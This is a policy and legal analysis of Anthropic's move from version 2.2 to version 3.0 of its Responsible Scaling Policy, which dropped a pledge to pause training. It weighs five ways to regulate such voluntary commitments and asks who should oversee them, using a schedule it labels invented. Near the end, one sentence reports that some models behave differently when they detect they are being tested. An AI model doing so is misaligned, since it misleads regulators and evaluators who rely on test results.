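Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) contains a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. The company matched safeguards to capability thresholds, such as a model's ability to significantly help someone with a science degree make a biological weapon. If a model crossed a threshold before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would use interim measures. If those failed, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights. It would also pause training of any equally or more capable model until the required security was in place.

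That explicit promise to pause training concerned ASL-3, a package of protections that Anthropic activated in May 2025. The company had not yet worked out most details of the safeguards for more dangerous models, but it promised to specify them before training or deploying those models. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

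Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic will keep the ASL-3 protections, publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and maintain a roadmap of safety goals that "are not hard commitments". Most of the stricter safeguards for future models are now recommendations.

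Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. In the first, it has a highly capable model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. In the second, it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can contain the risks, but it has not yet matched their ability to do so. "Highly capable" means roughly that the model could compress two years of recent AI progress into one. The company concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

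The escape clause makes the change smaller than it first appears. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes the change as a different starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards, which it could lower if rivals did not match them. It now starts from weaker safeguards, which it will strengthen if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

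### Reasons and reactions

Anthropic (2026) explained the change in an announcement the same day. It had found the thresholds hard to apply, because its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge but even a long laboratory trial had not settled how dangerous the models were. It also said that Washington had turned against regulation and that one company might be unable to achieve the strongest safeguards alone. In the new policy, Anthropic adds that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace of development.

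The announcement is candid about these difficulties but does not use the word "pause". Someone who read only the announcement would learn that Anthropic had adopted "more realistic unilateral commitments", but not which promise it had given up. Journalists were more direct; Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, for example, opened with the dropped pledge.

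Much of the criticism was about trust. Sarah Myers West, quoted in AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, had understood the old policy to mean the company would stop building models it could not control. Williams and Freund worried that other developers would copy the retreat but not the new reports. They also thought a real pause would have been a more credible warning than a published report of unacceptable risk.

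Still, they came to view the change more favourably than they had at first. Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard, and they had always doubted that it would actually pause. They thought it better to drop the pledge openly than to keep it and use the escape clause later. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, took a position between the two camps. As quoted by thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but also thought people who break promises should be held accountable.

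### Voluntarism and truthfulness

Under voluntarism, the change was lawful and Anthropic owed outsiders nothing beforehand. Under its own rules, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, had to propose any change, and the board had to approve it in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body. An outsider could not have sued if Anthropic had skipped a step.

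Shareholders might have a little more scope to sue. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose, and shareholders with a large enough stake can sue them for failing to do so. But Delaware law strongly protects directors who are informed and have no conflict of interest.

Under a truthfulness duty, Anthropic could drop the pledge as long as it stopped presenting it as current. It would have to check its sales material and customer contracts as well as the policy's web page. The Federal Trade Commission or a state attorney general could bring a complaint, and a court could order the company to stop making misleading claims but not to restore the pledge.

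The period before February raises a harder question. The old policy's opening words sound unconditional, but the exception was in a footnote. The FTC has long held that fine print does not cure a misleading headline. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic gave many people the impression that the pledge was binding and failed to correct it. Anthropic could reply that the policy openly described how the company could change it. The FTC would also have to show that the pledge mattered to customers.

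### A duty to publish and follow

California's SB 53 had been in force for less than eight weeks when Anthropic dropped the pledge. The company keeps a separate framework for complying with the law, and it notes in the new policy that it uses "catastrophic risk" in the plain sense, not the statutory one. The law's duty to publish and follow a safety framework therefore probably didn't cover the pledge, and Anthropic could drop it without justifying the decision to the state.

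If the Responsible Scaling Policy had instead been Anthropic's framework under the act, the change would still have been lawful. Anthropic published the new text and its reasons at once, within the act's deadline. Only the attorney general could have sued, and only for a civil penalty. The duty would have mattered more before the change. A company that trained a model past a threshold without the promised safeguards would have broken the law on 23 February but not on 25 February.

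The old policy's rules for its own amendment would also have been enforceable. Anthropic had promised to update the public version "before any changes take effect" and to record any differences in a change log. The new policy took effect on the day the company announced it. Its log entry has two sentences, which call the update a "comprehensive rewrite" and link to an explanation, while the entry for the 2024 revision describes eleven changes under separate headings.

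On these assumptions, the attorney general might have had a stronger case about the paperwork than about the pause. Anthropic could answer that publishing a few hours before the change took effect was enough and that the linked page served as the record. The question is less likely to arise again, because the company now promises only to publish changes "prior to or on" the date they take effect.

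### Fifty days of engagement

A good-faith engagement duty would have required Anthropic to hold talks before it decided. Under a hypothetical statute, a developer would have to give 45 days' notice before weakening a commitment, hold talks with a regulator, and keep the old text in force during those talks. Anthropic could have followed a schedule like the one below to have the new policy in effect on 24 February. All the earlier dates are invented.

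| Date in 2026 | Step | Evidence of good faith | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 January | Anthropic gives notice and sends both texts | A list of every commitment it would weaken, with the pause at the top | A note that a "comprehensive rewrite" is coming |
| 12 January | It discloses its evidence | Test results, estimates of what stronger security would cost, and earlier drafts | Material that is already public, or claims of secrecy with no offer to let a vetted expert look |
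| 23 January | The two sides meet | The chief executive attends and is willing to take a different text to the board | Policy staff take notes, and the company has already briefed journalists on the final version |
| 30 January | The regulator sends counterproposals | Anthropic answers its technical questions | Anthropic starts training a model that the old text would have stopped |
| 9 February | Anthropic responds in writing | A specific reason for each proposal it rejects | The same paragraph about competition in reply to each |
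| 20 February | The board decides | The directors have read the counterproposals and the replies | Minutes show that they settled the matter in December |
| 24 February | The new policy takes effect | The public explanation matches the one the regulator received | A new reason appears, or an old one disappears |

The board's minutes would be the most important entry in the last column because they could show whether the directors still considered the decision open. No entry in that column would prove bad faith on its own.

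The regulator could have tested Anthropic's reasons in January. Anthropic illustrated how hard the higher safeguards are by quoting a report from the research organisation RAND, which describes its fifth and highest security level as "currently not possible". But the level that moved into the industry-wide recommendations is RAND's fourth. The regulator could have asked why the fifth level being impossible was a reason to drop the fourth. There may be a good answer, since Anthropic had warned in the old policy that the most advanced models might need more security than the policy's equivalent of the fourth level. An engagement duty would have required Anthropic to give that answer, with supporting estimates.

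It could also have asked about the timing. *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reports that the Pentagon was demanding unrestricted use of Anthropic's technology that same week, with a deadline of Friday, 27 February. *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*, a CNN report by Duffy and Eadicicco, connected the two events in its headline. The coincidence is weak evidence of a hidden motive, because the Pentagon wanted fewer limits on how it used the models, while the policy change concerned when Anthropic would stop training them. Dario Amodei also publicly refused the demand two days after the policy change. Drafts dated before the dispute would have largely settled the question.

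The regulator's counterproposals would have been the most useful part. An obvious one was to keep the pledge and use the escape clause if necessary. Williams and Freund explain why Anthropic might reject that. A threshold that triggers a pause gives a company a reason to conclude that its model has not crossed it, and the escape clause gives it a reason to argue that its own contribution to the risk is small. The regulator could then have suggested letting an outsider decide whether a model had crossed the threshold, and Anthropic would have had to explain what was wrong with that too.

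Less burdensome proposals were also available. Williams and Freund suggest requiring board approval before the company deploys models above a certain capability level, and setting minimum staffing or investment for the roadmap's goals. A regulator could also have asked for earlier outside review of the risk reports. The new policy requires such review only if a report covers a highly capable model and the company has redacted the public version so heavily that readers could not judge its conclusions. Anthropic explains that there are no well-established organisations for this work, but it could still have agreed to start by a set date.

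After considering all this, Anthropic could still have dropped the pause as it did, and it probably would have. Its main reason was the conduct of companies that were not at the meeting, and no single regulator's offer could have changed that by February. But Anthropic might well have accepted some of the less demanding proposals and written a fuller change log.

If Anthropic had refused to meet or held sham talks, the regulator could have taken it to a tribunal or a court. The court could have ordered real talks, kept the old policy in force until they ended, and imposed a penalty for sham talks. It could not have ordered Anthropic to keep the pledge permanently merely because the pledge was wise.

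Keeping the old policy in force for 50 days would have been a small burden for Anthropic, because it already had its ASL-3 protections and described the change as preparation for capabilities it had not reached. The same 50 days would be a heavy burden for a developer with a finished model that had just crossed a threshold. The duty would therefore give a regulator the most leverage over developers that wait until a promise becomes inconvenient, and it would encourage developers to raise problems early.

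Anthropic has also kept revising its policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) took effect on 2 April, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) on 8 July. Going by the version numbers, Anthropic made four revisions in 134 days. If each had required 45 days' notice, the notice periods would have totalled 180 days, so some would have had to overlap. A workable statute would exempt corrections and improvements and let a developer combine several proposed changes in one round of talks.

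### A government-set standard

Under a government-set standard, Anthropic's right to edit its own policy would hardly matter. If the law forbade training or releasing a model above a certain capability without approved safeguards, Anthropic would still be bound by that rule after deleting its pledge. It could apply for an exemption if the statute provided one. The regulator could order the company to halt training or withdraw the model, and fine it if it refused.

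This regime is the only one of the five that directly addresses Anthropic's reason for withdrawing the commitment, because it would also bind Anthropic's competitors. The company accepts much of this argument. It writes in its new policy that its recommendations would probably work best if third parties oversaw all the relevant developers and decided which safety arguments were adequate. Williams and Freund think that, by its own logic, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation.

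The standard would be hard to write. Anthropic's experience with ambiguous tests suggests that a legislature could set a threshold nobody can reliably measure. Requiring a "strong argument" for safety, as Anthropic recommends, avoids that problem but leaves a great deal to the regulator's judgement. A mistaken standard would also apply to every developer at once, and none could drop it after a few weeks of talks.

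### Choosing the counterpart

The schedule above assumed a regulator, but a legislature could name an auditor or employees' representatives instead. The choice is hard because the candidates who know the most tend to have the least independence or power.

An outside auditor could understand the evidence on thresholds and security better than most officials. Under Anthropic's new policy, such reviewers need experience with evaluations of dangerous capabilities, and their income and success should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. The reviewing organisation cannot have a financial stake in Anthropic, and the people involved cannot be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone who works there. These conditions could rule out many candidates, because the field is small and its experts often know each other.

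An auditor cannot strike, but it can put pressure on a developer by publishing its findings. Anthropic would ask its reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days and would let them criticise its conduct as long as they kept confidential information secret. A damning report before the February change might have embarrassed the company more than a private meeting with an official. But Anthropic chooses the reviewers, and a reviewer who wants to be chosen again has a reason to be gentle. A statute could let a public body choose them instead. A government safety institute without enforcement powers, such as Britain's, similarly has the expertise but can do little except complain if a developer ignores its advice.

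Employees know the company's real reasons better than any outsider, and they can put pressure on it. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within a week. That episode shows how much power AI researchers have, although they used it to bring back a chief executive rather than to enforce a safety promise.

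Employees who own shares may also have a reason to oppose a pause, since they stand to lose money if their company pauses while its rivals continue. They would also fail Anthropic's independence test for its reviewers. A union would face a legal obstacle, because the American duty to bargain probably does not cover a pledge to protect the public from future models. On subjects outside that duty, a union may make proposals but may not insist on them to the point of deadlock, so a strike to save the pause might have been unlawful. A legislature that wanted to use employees' leverage would have to change that rule and create representatives where no union exists.

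A regulator has no leverage over a voluntary promise unless a statute provides it. Rost rates accountability as strong in US oversight of AI medical devices, where advisory committees examine the evidence and the Food and Drug Administration can withdraw a product. The rating is one analyst's judgement, and those devices are far easier to assess than frontier models. Some models now behave differently when they detect a test, so a regulator that relied on a developer's own results could reach the wrong conclusion even if the developer was honest.

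A regulator still seems the best choice for the February change, because only a regulator could have asked Anthropic's rivals the same questions. It could also have appointed an auditor to examine the confidential evidence and given employees a protected way to report if the official reasons were false. A federal agency would have been an awkward choice that week because another part of the government was pressing Anthropic to loosen its restrictions. A state office would have been less involved in that dispute, but it would have needed technical staff and the power to keep the old policy in force during the talks.
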